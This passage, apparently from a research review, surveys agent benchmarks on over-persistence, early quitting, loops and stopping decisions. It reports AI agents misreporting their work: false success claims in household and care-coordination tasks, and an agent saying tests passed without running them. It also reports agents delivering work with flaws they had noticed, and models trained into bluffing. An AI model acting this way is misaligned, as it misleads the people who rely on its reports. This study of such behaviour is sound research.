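Qwen3-Coder 30B left the help tool unused in about four out of five blocked runs, but it did not run to the limit either. With the basic tools, it ended 96.5 per cent of these runs by correctly marking its work as unverified, without requesting the change that would have let the work continue.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues then added a monitor to this model's harness. The monitor looks for patterns in the history, such as a refused edit, a different owner and a refused permission change for the same file. When it finds one, the harness adds a message that lists these observations, suggests considering what work is still possible, and includes a partly completed ticket.

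They tested the monitor on 102 new tasks, with the help tool available throughout. The share of runs in which the agent asked for help at a persistent barrier rose from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent. After each request, a script removed the fault and let the agent continue. The share of runs in which the agent solved the task rose from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent.

The gains came where the message appeared. When the agent could not write to the source folder, requests for help rose from 4 to 79 out of 102 runs. When it lost its connection, which does not trigger a message, they went from 62 to 59. The message contained only facts already in the history, so the model had the facts it needed but did not act on them. It may have been unable to connect observations from different steps, which would be a capability failure under the conditions of the run, or it may have connected them and needed prompting to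 ask for help. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the message both connected the observations and offered a ticket.

A tool for asking questions helps an agent less when nothing visibly fails. A locked folder produces an error message, but an agent that fills in a missing detail with a guess may never notice that it has guessed. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 tasks and let agents ask about them. With all the details, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask, it solved 39.3 per cent, and GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0 to 17.3 per cent. The drop is steep partly because one unasked question is enough to fail a task, but GPT-5.4 also resolved only 22.7 per cent of the gaps.

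### Does training for completion cause over-persistence?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. They trained no models, so they did not test this, but the reward in *Bench2Robust* (2026) shows how it could happen. A completed task earns up to 1. An unfinished one earns up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took. The paper acknowledges that the reward gives no credit for correctly stopping on an impossible task. On such a task, the agent can raise its score by trying something else, without penalty as long as it doesn't repeat itself.

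The most direct evidence comes from *AbstentionBench* (2025), which compared versions of a Llama-based model from successive stages of training. The model became worse at declining unanswerable questions after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But declining a single question is a much simpler decision than abandoning a repair halfway through.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in agents. In *AgentAbstain*, they tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out and held back correctly on 59.1 per cent of those they should not have. In some tasks, the reason to hold back emerged only during the run. In 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the agent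 went ahead after receiving that reason in a tool result.

Training for completion can't be the whole explanation, because it would make better agents worse at holding back, and only some are. Liu and colleagues found that newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting but worse at holding back, while newer Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points. Training for completion also doesn't explain why the GPT-5.6 models never ran to the limit at ImpasseBench's persistent barriers, or why other agents stop early with hours left.

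Rewarding success does not always make models persistent, either. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning did not reliably teach models to try again after failing to find something in an image. The researchers had to keep failed attempts from ending the search during training. Persistence can also come from the harness. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the harness includes an instruction to finish the task and makes the agent resume work up to six times if it stops too soon.

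Rewarding only completion probably contributes to over-persistence in some models, because correct stops earn no reward. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model, rewarding correct stops in only one, and run both on ImpasseBench. In a related experiment, Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over to a kind of task it had not trained on, which suggests that this kind of behavior is trainable.

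### Reaching a goal and reporting it

An agent that has reached its goal should also stop, and most tests give it no credit if it wanders on until time runs out. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, scored reaching the goal separately from reporting it. They tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, such as opening a fridge or checking whether a microwave is closed. At each step, the agent received one image from its own viewpoint and no message about whether its last action had worked. It had to end the run with a report. The two scores are

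$$W = \mathbb{1}[\text{the goal holds at the end}], \qquad B = W \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the agent ends with a correct report}]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4 per cent of tasks and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9 per cent. But Doubao reached the goal and correctly reported reaching it in 37.1 per cent of all tasks, compared with 17.4 per cent for InternVL. In 201 of the 399 tasks where InternVL reached the goal, it never sent a report and mostly kept moving around the home. Each of the ten models studied in detail averaged no more than about two steps between reaching the goal and reporting it, in the tasks where it reported correctly.

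Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, falsely reported success in 650 of the 1,000 tasks. Across the ten models, 65 to 88 per cent of false success reports came when the agent had made zero progress, meaning it had not moved measurably closer to its target or changed anything that mattered to the task.

Chen, Fang and colleagues offer two explanations for the false report. The model may have misjudged the situation, or it may have used the report as a default way to end the run. Zero progress does not show which is right, because an agent that clicks on the wrong object also makes no progress and gets no signal that the click failed. If the agent knew the goal was unmet and could have continued, the false report was also early quitting and a commitment failure. If it believed it had succeeded, the fault lay in its perception or reasoning.

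To test whether trouble with moving and reaching caused the bad endings, the researchers told agents when an object was too far away or something blocked their path. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching the goal then rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its rate of correctly reported success rose by 13.0 points. Easier movement did little to improve InternVL's and Claude Sonnet 4's decisions about when to stop. InternVL ran into obstacles less often, but its correctly reported successes rose by only 1.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23.0 points, but its correctly reported successes rose by just 0.9 points, partly because more runs ended without any report.

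Training can produce false reports even in a model that can tell the truth. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. Answering "yes" without a valid proof always earned a reward $b$. Answering "no" earned $r$ only if the model supplied valid evidence, which it managed with probability $p$. When the true answer is "no", honesty therefore pays better on average only if

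$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of their models had $p = 0.66$, so the reward for a supported "no" had to be more than about 1.5 times the reward for an unsupported "yes". No training run above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing, but in most set-ups, runs far enough below the threshold did. In one set-up, after the model had learned to bluff, a probe could still read the correct answer from its activations. So a false report need not come from inability, although nobody has shown that the models in the household test learned to report success this way.

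### Working on after the correct patch

Coding agents often continue after they have fixed the bug. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's own tests on each version. The agents never saw these tests or their results. If the first correct version appears at step $F$ and the run ends at step $S$, then

$$\text{termination lag} = S - F, \qquad \text{share of the run} = \frac{S-F}{S}$$

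The table gives medians for solved runs in the main experiments. Each column's median is calculated separately, so the lag does not always equal the difference between the two steps.

| Model | Tasks | First correct version (step) | End of run (step) | Lag (steps) | Share of the run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Python | 30 | 48 | 16 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Nine languages | 34 | 54 | 18 | 37 |
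| Laguna-XS.2 | Python | 38 | 95 | 57 | 60 |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Nine languages | 50 | 108 | 56 | 54 |

The newer Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, tested on the Python tasks, had shares of 54 and 36 per cent.

These late steps may be useful checking. In the settings where Cim and colleagues classified them, agents spent 48 to 63 per cent of these steps running tests or otherwise verifying the repair, and another 15 to 29 per cent looking through the code. An agent cannot know at step $F$ that its repair will pass tests it has never seen, whereas ImpasseBench places $t^*$ at the point where the agent's own observations are enough to justify stopping.

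The study's figures support some checking before submitting. About 44 per cent of Qwen3-Coder's Python runs ever reached a correct version. The first edit was already correct in 82 per cent of those, or about 36 per cent of all runs ($0.82 \times 0.44$). Submitting every first edit would therefore have lowered the model's success rate from 43.8 to about 36 per cent. For Laguna on the nine-language tasks, the same calculation gives a fall from 48 to about 25 per cent.

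Continuing takes extra steps and can also undo a correct fix. In 1 to 8 per cent of runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and finished with the bug unfixed. Always submitting the first edit would leave more bugs unfixed than this, but a better stopping rule might avoid many of both kinds of failure.

A late check is worthwhile if it can reveal something new, for example by testing the repair on a different input. Rerunning a reliable test on unchanged code is wasted effort. Cim and colleagues count both as verification, so the lag is an upper limit on wasted effort. Laguna solved more of the same Python tasks than Qwen3-Coder, 56.0 per cent against 43.8, despite a lag of 57 steps against 16. The lag is therefore weaker evidence of over-persistence than the 38.9 calls in ImpasseBench, which agents made after their own observations had shown that they were blocked.

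## Records of real runs: when agents quit and what they leave undone

Logs of ordinary runs show how often agents stop early, when they stop and what they did just before, but rarely why. In an experiment such as ImpasseBench, the researchers know what the agent could still do and what it had seen, while someone reading a log usually has to infer both.

### Stopping with time left

*Long-Horizon Scaling* examines stopping in two benchmarks where agents can keep improving their work until time runs out. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up software or developing a model, with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Seven models attempted each task three times in the same harness, and 665 of the 756 runs left complete records. FrontierSWE gives agents up to 20 hours for a software-engineering task, and its public records cover 1,517 runs of nine models. In both benchmarks, a program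 scores the work that agents submit along the way, and the best score counts.

On AutoLab, 66 per cent of runs ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32 per cent of the budget, or about 38 minutes into a two-hour task. On FrontierSWE, 77 per cent of runs ended before the limit, at a median of 53 per cent of it, or between ten and eleven hours. FrontierSWE doesn't record why runs end, but nearly all of these runs ended shortly after the agent had submitted work.

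The table shows how much the models differed on AutoLab. The second-to-last column divides the points gained after the first 5 per cent of the budget by the time the agent was allowed, and the last column divides them by the time it worked.

| Model | Runs ended by the agent (%) | Median share of budget used (%) | Gain per budget allowed | Gain per budget worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 21 | 32.3 | 118.6 |
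| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87 | 21 | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72 | 64 | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63 | 68 | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 95 | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51 | 99 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 | 100 | 51.2 | 59.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped soonest and gained the least relative to the time allowed, but they gained the most relative to the time they worked. Stopping early partly explains that higher rate, because the easiest gains come first. But Gemini still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third when the researchers compared all seven models between 5 and 20 per cent of the budget, when most runs were still going, so poor performance was not why these two models stopped.

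Early stops also affect what a benchmark measures. A stopped run gains nothing more, so the average score of all runs rises at a rate of

$$\text{average gain rate} = S(t)\,r(t)$$

where $S(t)$ is the share of runs still working at time $t$ and $r(t)$ is the average gain rate of those runs. On AutoLab, the average gain rate fell from 79.7 points per budget early on to 9.1 later, while the share still working fell from 0.81 to 0.44. On a logarithmic scale, agents leaving account for $\ln(0.81/0.44)/\ln(79.7/9.1)$, or about 28 per cent, of the slowdown. A reader of the average curve could mistake that part for agents running out of ability.

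### What happens just before a stop

Agents that ended their own runs in AutoLab claimed in 86.7 per cent of their final messages that the work was complete. In 26.4 per cent, they claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or the point of diminishing returns. They mentioned the time in only 3.4 per cent of these messages. Across all runs, agents checked the clock in only about a tenth.

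In about 11 per cent of the stops, the agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. None of these was a decision to quit, but in a harness that treats any message without a tool call as the end of the turn, a formatting slip looks the same in the log as quitting.

Agents' claims of completion are somewhat informative. When the agent claimed to have reached an optimum or limit, another run of the same model on the same task overtook the stopped run in 24 per cent of cases. The figure was 46 per cent when the agent claimed only to be finished, and 66 per cent when the run ended by accident.

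The longer agents had gone without an improvement, the less likely they were to stop. The researchers compared runs of the same model on the same task after the same amount of time. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement lowered the odds of stopping by about 41 per cent on AutoLab and 35 per cent on FrontierSWE. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agents stopped because they had run out of ideas.

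Whether an agent has recently submitted work explains this pattern better than whether it has recently improved that work. Once the researchers accounted for the time since the last submission, a recent improvement no longer predicted a stop, and neither did the current score. The last submission before a stop was also less likely than the run's other submissions to set a new best score (26 per cent against 47 per cent on AutoLab, and 30 per cent against 44 per cent on FrontierSWE).

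It is still unclear whether agents stop because they treat submitting work as the end of the job, or decide to finish first and then make one last submission. In AutoLab, agents stopped soon after 31 per cent of the submissions whose labels suggested wrapping up, compared with 4.6 per cent of the others. When an agent stopped soon after a submission labelled this way, it had probably decided to finish before submitting.

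### What the unused time was worth

To estimate what agents gave up by stopping, the researchers matched each stopped run with other runs of the same model on the same task that were still working and had scores within five points of it, out of 100, when it stopped. By the deadline, the matched runs had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

The agents that continued may have had a better idea to try, which matching runs by score would not reveal. When the researchers also matched AutoLab runs on recent progress, the later gains were between 4.7 and 8.4 points, so a difference in recent progress does not explain the result. A more direct test, which neither benchmark ran, is to make agents continue after they try to stop. *Long-Horizon Scaling* cites an experiment on three selected runs in which the harness told agents that had declared completion to keep working, and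 their scores rose by 7 to 25 per cent. Those agents could evidently have done more, although three selected runs are weak evidence of how common this is.

It is harder to say whether such stops count as early quitting than it was for the checkout agent, which had forty tests to pass and still failed two. An AutoLab agent has to score as high as it can, so there is almost always something left to try, and the task doesn't specify how much effort is enough. Singh's proposal, that an agent should decide at the start how much effort a goal deserves, fits these tasks better than a rule that forbids stopping until the goal is achieved or impossible. These agents rarely checked how much of their budget they had used, so the budget may not have set that amount in practice.

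### Headroom and the value of continuing

A harness that wants to stop wasteful runs needs some sign that further work will not pay. A common choice is a patience rule, which ends a run after a set time without improvement. *Long-Horizon Scaling* compares this with headroom, the distance between a run's best score and a level that other runs reach on the same task:

$$g = R - B$$

Here $B$ is the run's best score so far and $R$ is the reference level. The researchers' stopping rule sets $R$ at the 75th percentile of other models' final scores.

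In one AutoLab task, two runs of GLM-5.2 had each gone about 10 per cent of the budget without improving. A patience rule, which stops a run after a set stretch without improvement, would have treated them alike, but the run with 65 points later gained another 22.7 and the run with 91 gained 1.0.

Across the data, a long period without improvement made a new best score less likely in the next step, especially on FrontierSWE, but had no detectable effect on the size of the improvement. Runs with more room to improve made larger jumps. Compared with other runs of the same model on the same task, a run ten points behind made jumps 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. Its expected gain over the next tenth of the budget was 2.4 and 3.0 points higher, respectively.

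The researchers turn this into a model of when to stop. Time has a price, and the expected net gain from one more step is

$$D = \pi(x)\,\mu(g) - c$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the chance of a new best score when the last one came $x$ ago, $\mu(g)$ is its expected size at headroom $g$, and $c$ is the price of the step. The model assumes that the chance never rises with elapsed time or with time since the last improvement, and that the expected size never falls as headroom grows.

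In this invented example, using the full budget deducts 15 points. Each step uses 2.5 per cent of the budget, so it deducts 0.375 points. The reference level is 90, and the chance of a new best is 10 per cent straight after an improvement but 5 per cent after a long stretch without one.

| Best score | Headroom | Expected size of the next improvement | Net gain straight after an improvement | Net gain after a long wait |
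|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 25 | 14 | +1.025 | +0.325 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| 88 | 2 | 2 | −0.175 | −0.275 |

The run at 65 should continue even after the long wait, since $0.05 \times 14 - 0.375$ is positive. The run at 88 should stop even if it has just improved. The wait matters for the run at 80, because after a long one the next step alone isn't worth taking. But an improvement would make further ones more likely, and the model isn't enough to determine whether to continue. When the researchers applied estimates from real runs, the wait changed the one-step decision at about 20 per cent of steps on AutoLab and 28 per cent on FrontierSWE.

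An agent working alone does not know what other models scored, so it cannot calculate headroom this way. An agent that stops with a lot of headroom may have honestly misjudged how much was left to gain, which would not be a commitment failure.

### Restarting agents that quit

Both benchmarks record scores throughout each run, so the researchers can test harness rules on old records. Suppose an agent quits at 20 per cent of its budget and the rule is to restart. The replay then takes another recorded run of the same model on the same task, counts its progress up to 80 per cent of the budget, and keeps the better of the two runs' scores.

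The table shows the effect of several rules, in points. The last two rows compare rules that use half the agent time budget on average.

| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart when the agent quits | One run | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Also restart after 20% of the budget without improvement | Restarting only when the agent quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Replace a working run with a fresh one at 10% of the budget | Letting it continue | −5.8 | −5.1 |
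| Restart when the agent quits, but return the last result | One run | −7.7 | −8.6 |
| Stop when headroom no longer justifies the time | Best simpler rule | +5.9 | +5.4 |
| The same rule using time since the last improvement instead of headroom | Best simpler rule | +2.6 | +1.2 |

Restarting after an agent quit helped because it used time the agent had left unused. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which left the most time unused, gained 13.4 and 7.3 points on AutoLab. But restarting a stalled run lowered scores, because it discarded accumulated work, often from runs that could still have improved a lot. Even when an AutoLab run had gone 30 per cent of its budget without improving, continuing it beat starting again by 6.2 points.

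The restart results do not show that an agent that quit could have carried on, because a fresh run gets a new chance to find a good approach and doesn't inherit a history full of failed attempts. The replay also assumes that an agent would behave the same way if the harness showed it a shorter budget. This is plausible for agents that rarely check the time, but it is untested.

### Closing a case with work outstanding

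Unfinished work is easier to identify when a task has a fixed list of requirements. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) had agents arrange care for simulated patients, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker, obtaining a prescription and ordering the walker from a supplier. They based the 47 cases on real ones and ran 14 models three times on each. An agent could take up to 150 actions on a case and close it at any time.

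Of the 1,974 runs, 1,053 missed at least one required outcome. In 744 of these, or 71 per cent, the agent closed the case with required work unfinished. Only 219 reached the action limit. Agents that closed the case early had usually done some of the work, since only 3 per cent of those runs contained no attempt to change anything in the simulated world.

The agents did not have the list of required outcomes, which may explain some of this apparently widespread early quitting. They had to discover much of what a case needed by asking the patient, clinics and insurers. Of the 834 incomplete runs that ended before the action limit, 688 still lacked a fact, document or status that the agent should have obtained. An agent that never learns about a necessary document may close the case believing that nothing remains to be done.

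Vasudevan and colleagues tested what held the agents back by giving two models a route known to work. Gemini 3.7 Flash then completed 91.5 per cent of cases without breaking any rules, up from 29.8 per cent, and Muse Spark 1.2 completed 97.2 per cent, up from 44.0 per cent. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle for these models was finding the route.

These two models nearly always followed a known route to its end, which is evidence against the idea that they simply abandon long tasks. But a route both gives the agent the missing steps and lets it see how much is left to do. Without one, an agent also has to decide how long to keep looking for requirements it might have missed. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have stopped looking too soon, since it used only 46 steps per case on average and none of its failed runs reached the limit. To separate stopping too soon from being unable to find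 the missing steps, researchers could tell agents only that the case was still incomplete each time they tried to close it. If the agents then found the missing steps, stopping too soon would have been a large part of the problem.

Taking more actions did not guarantee success. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, used all 150 actions in 54 per cent of its runs but reached every outcome in only 7.8 per cent.

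The agents' closing messages were unreliable too. Human reviewers found 717 messages that clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of those claims, or 32 per cent, were false. Claude Opus 5's claims were correct 88 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's were correct 30 per cent of the time. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately on how to classify the messages, and others settled the disagreements.

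### Research agents that see a flaw and leave it

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, the study that recorded the 65-second run, found that research agents stopped too early in 129 of 800 runs and persisted with a dead end in 162. Each model ran 100 tasks, so the counts below are also percentages.

| Model | Ended prematurely | Persisted with a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 21 |
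| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9 | 15 |
| MiniMax M3 | 10 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 | 20 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44 | 27 |

Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5 mini quit most often, but they also persisted most with dead ends. That fits poor judgement about when to stop better than a general lack of persistence, which should have made them abandon dead ends sooner. The harness may also have contributed, because GPT-5 mini was the only model run in Codex and Gemini the only one run in Gemini CLI. Premature endings still ranged from 6 to 23 per cent among the other six models, which all ran in Claude Code.

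Another AI agent assigned these labels after reading the full records. The researchers checked its labels against those of human experts on 50 runs, but they consider labels that depend on an agent's reasoning less reliable than those tied to a file or result. The runs had fixed limits on time and tokens, so the researchers could not rule out that a shrinking budget caused some runs to end prematurely.

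Far more often, in 660 of the 800 runs, an agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the work unchanged. In one run, the agent had to find out whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a deep neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4 per cent lower. But the network had learned so little that it did barely better than predicting the average every time. The agent noticed this and wrote in its review that the headline finding was "uninterpretable". With very little work, it could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison. It did neither, and its abstract still opened with the 22.4 per cent figure.

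This is some of the clearest evidence of commitment failure in the logs, because a repair was feasible and the agent had said the work was inadequate. However, the instructions may have encouraged it to leave the flaw alone. They made review the last of six stages, with no repair stage after it, and told the agent to name the weakest point in its report and to hedge its conclusion if the evidence was weak. Sending the agent back to work after the review would show how many of these flaws it could fix.

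Another agent had to recover hidden physical quantities in six problems, and its score was the average over all six. By its fourth attempt, it scored −12.1 on one problem, which lowered the average to −2.03. The agent noted in its log that this problem was the dominant one. After one more unsuccessful try, it concluded that the data limited how well it could do there, and it spent its remaining effort raising its score on a problem it had already won from 0.38 to 0.79. This added only 0.07 to the average, whereas halving the deficit on the worst problem would have added about 1.0. If the agent believed that further progress was impossible, the theory of commitment allows it to give up that sub-goal. Its fault would then be forming this belief on thin evidence.

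Some apparent quitting came from confusion about how the harness worked. An agent running on Qwen3.7-Max started a forecasting job in the background and ended its turn by asking, "What would you like me to focus on next?" There was no user to answer, so the harness killed the job and the run produced nothing. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 started training a model and relied on the harness to wake it later, as a tool message had indicated. The harness shut the session down before training finished. Sonnet had not abandoned the goal, and the harness was at least partly at fault because the message was misleading.

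### Plans in developers' sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents in their own projects. Unlike benchmarks, these sessions show how agents behave when a developer is present to steer them. In the 2,646 sessions that allowed it, they compared the agent's stated plan with the tool calls it then made.

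They sorted planned steps and tool calls into six types, such as reading, writing and executing, and measured how much of the plan appeared in the log in the planned order:

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

$P$ is the sequence of planned steps, $|P|$ is its length, $L$ is the sequence of actions, and $\mathrm{LCS}$ is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If an agent plans to read, write and execute but executes, reads and writes, the longest shared sequence is "read, write", so divergence is $1 - 2/3$, or 0.33. The abandonment rate is the share of planned action types that the agent never carried out, which is zero in this example.

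Average divergence was 0.357, and the average abandonment rate was 27.7 per cent. These measures are rough. A plan to read pricing.py, change it and run the tests would count as followed exactly if the agent read and changed checkout.py instead, then ran the tests. A typical session had six planned steps and 59 actions, so the steps of a short plan could appear in the right order by chance. On the other hand, about a fifth of the planned steps in a hand-checked sample were not in the agent's text, because the language model that extracted them had misread it.

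It is also unclear what counts as the agent's plan. Some agents kept a task list with a special tool and also described their next steps in prose. In the 535 sessions that had both, the two agreed poorly ($F_1$ score of 0.275, where 1 is a perfect match). Agents tended to write the task list early, in terms of the user's request, and the prose later, after reading the code. An agent can therefore depart from one plan while following the other, so a change of plan in a log is weak evidence of thrashing unless the agent also undoes its work or makes no progress.

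Departing from a plan didn't seem to harm the result. Developers were no more likely to change or remove the agent's code after sessions that diverged widely from the plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Developers may leave poor code in place, but the finding fits the idea that an agent can stay committed to a goal while changing how it pursues it.

The closing reports were even less complete than the plans, mentioning an average of 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. Some brevity is sensible, but manual checks also found claims with no support in the log. In one session, the agent searched through the test files without running them, then wrote that all tests had passed.

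Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions. Part of this relationship follows from the measure. If the log contains the whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. The plan can be the closer match only when the agent departs from it. This makes the correlation weaker evidence that agents rewrite their history to fit their plans.

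### One query, 254 times

Engineers at the software company Funnel randomly assigned users' tasks to either GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8 in the same data-analysis agent (armincat, 2026, *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*). GLM-5.2 sent an identical database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another, even though every call succeeded.

In one of the two, the model reran a query to get more data, but the tool showed only the first 20 rows of a result, so running it again could only return the same preview. A harness that looked for error messages would have found none, but a rule that compares both the call and its result, as *DeLoop* does, would have flagged the first repeat.

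The engineers also found faults in their own software. Saved instructions referred to tables and fields that did not exist, some tools returned unclear results, and nothing blocked repeated calls. Opus handled most of these problems. GLM took 7.8 seconds per model call, compared with 18.1 for Opus, but it averaged 19 tool calls per task to Opus's 11 and took 14 per cent longer overall.

Because the assignment was random, the difference in tool calls is good evidence that the model mattered. The preview limit and the lack of a block on repeated calls also mattered, since changing either could have ended the loop. We can't tell from the count whether GLM failed to recognise the limit or recognised it and had no other idea. Its reasoning before the second or third call would be more informative about this than the 250 repetitions that followed.

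### Loops written into the code

In some agents, the model has little control over whether a loop continues. *When Agents Do Not Stop* found 68 loops without an effective limit in the code of 47 agent projects. The paper introduces a tool that traces repeating paths through source code and checks whether a limit covers each one. Manual review rejected only six of the tool's 74 reports.

| Fault | Confirmed cases |
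|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or rejected answer without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Agents messaging each other without a limit on turns | 14 |
| A cycle in the workflow without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that restart the process without a limit | 7 |
| Other feedback between agents or evaluators | 5 |

One confirmed case is in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again, repeating this until the model requests a tool or produces usable text. Each attempt lengthens the history, which makes calls more expensive and could eventually fill the context window. Someone reading only the trajectory might conclude that the agent was stuck, although the program triggered every retry.

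Popular libraries for building agents offer limits on the number of steps, but a limit works only if it covers the path that repeats. If each run of an agent may take at most ten turns and an outer program keeps starting new runs, the ten-turn limit never ends the process. A program's exit may also depend on the model, as in another confirmed case where the program stops calling the model only if the model stops requesting web searches.

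These are faults in code, and the study did not measure how often they cause endless loops in practice. A model that gives a usable answer on the first try will never trigger NVIDIA's retry loop. A program could run well for months, then start looping after its owner switches to a model that returns empty answers more often. A cap on retries would remove the fault, which might otherwise be hidden by another change of model.

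## Diagnosing a failed run

The quickest way to diagnose a failed run is to read its trajectory and label what went wrong. Researchers have labelled thousands of runs this way, often using a language model to read them. The labels show which failures are common, but not whether the agent could have acted otherwise. Testing that requires rerunning the agent from the point of failure with one thing changed.

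### What researchers have found by labelling runs

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted 31 failed runs of GPT-4 and 32 of OpenAI's o1 by type of failure. GPT-4 repeated failed actions in more than a third of its failures, and o1 in only 2 of 32. But o1 abandoned the task early in half of its failures, compared with a quarter for GPT-4. That doesn't show that o1 quit more often, because when one kind of failure becomes rare, the others make up a larger share of what remains. Both models are now long out of date.

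The most widely used set of labels for agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It has 14 failure modes, including step repetition, premature termination and not knowing when to stop. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 310 runs on ITBench, a benchmark in which agents track down faults in computer systems.

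| Model | Runs | Mean recall (%) | Failure modes per failed run | Runs that lost earlier history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6 | 4.7 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4 | 5.3 | 24 |

Repetition was mostly harmless. More than 90 per cent of Kimi K2's successful runs contained it, since an agent may check the same measurement several times to see whether a fix has worked. Gemini repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Trouble with stopping was more closely linked to failure, and Kimi often quit just before solving the problem or carried on indefinitely. In 92 per cent of its failures, Kimi also acted inconsistently with its reasoning, often naming the right next step and then running a redundant command. This mismatch could reflect a failure of commitment or an inability to turn the plan into a working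 command, and the label is the same in both cases.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied how failures change as tasks get longer. They measured a task's length by the smallest number of actions that could complete it, so a simple task counts as short even if an agent spends fifty actions failing at it. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. Across more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, success rates held up at first as tasks grew, then dropped sharply. Planning errors and memory failures dominated the longer tasks.

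HORIZON separates memory failures in which a fact has dropped out of the model's context, which a harness can cause, from those in which the fact is still there but the agent ignores it. Over tasks of all lengths, these two categories and false assumptions together made up only 27.5 per cent of failures, so memory failures dominate only on long tasks. A language model assigned the labels. Its labels agreed well with one human expert's on 40 runs (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while two human experts agreed less well with each other (κ = 0.61).

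Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *OdysseyArena*, gave agents tasks with hidden rules, such as a row of lights in which each switch may also affect other lights. They read 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and allowed several labels per run:

| Label | Runs (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Explored too little | 38 |
| Failed to use information it had gathered | 27 |
| Repeated invalid actions | 13 |
| Could not plan | 2 |

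When Xu and colleagues told frontier models the rules of the lights task, the models solved it almost every time, so they could carry out the task but had lacked the rules. An agent that repeats an invalid action in this task may have no better theory to test. It may also have lost one, because the harness kept the record of actions and results but discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Some of the 27 failures labeled as memory failures could therefore be harness faults.

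*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, uses about 10,000 runs of seven models to divide failures into those of planning and acting, of monitoring progress, and of judging the outcome. It links each category to a skill, such as keeping track of state or correcting oneself. This is useful for deciding what to train, but it treats failures of commitment as failures of ability, because an agent that can check its work but doesn't gets the same label as one that can't.

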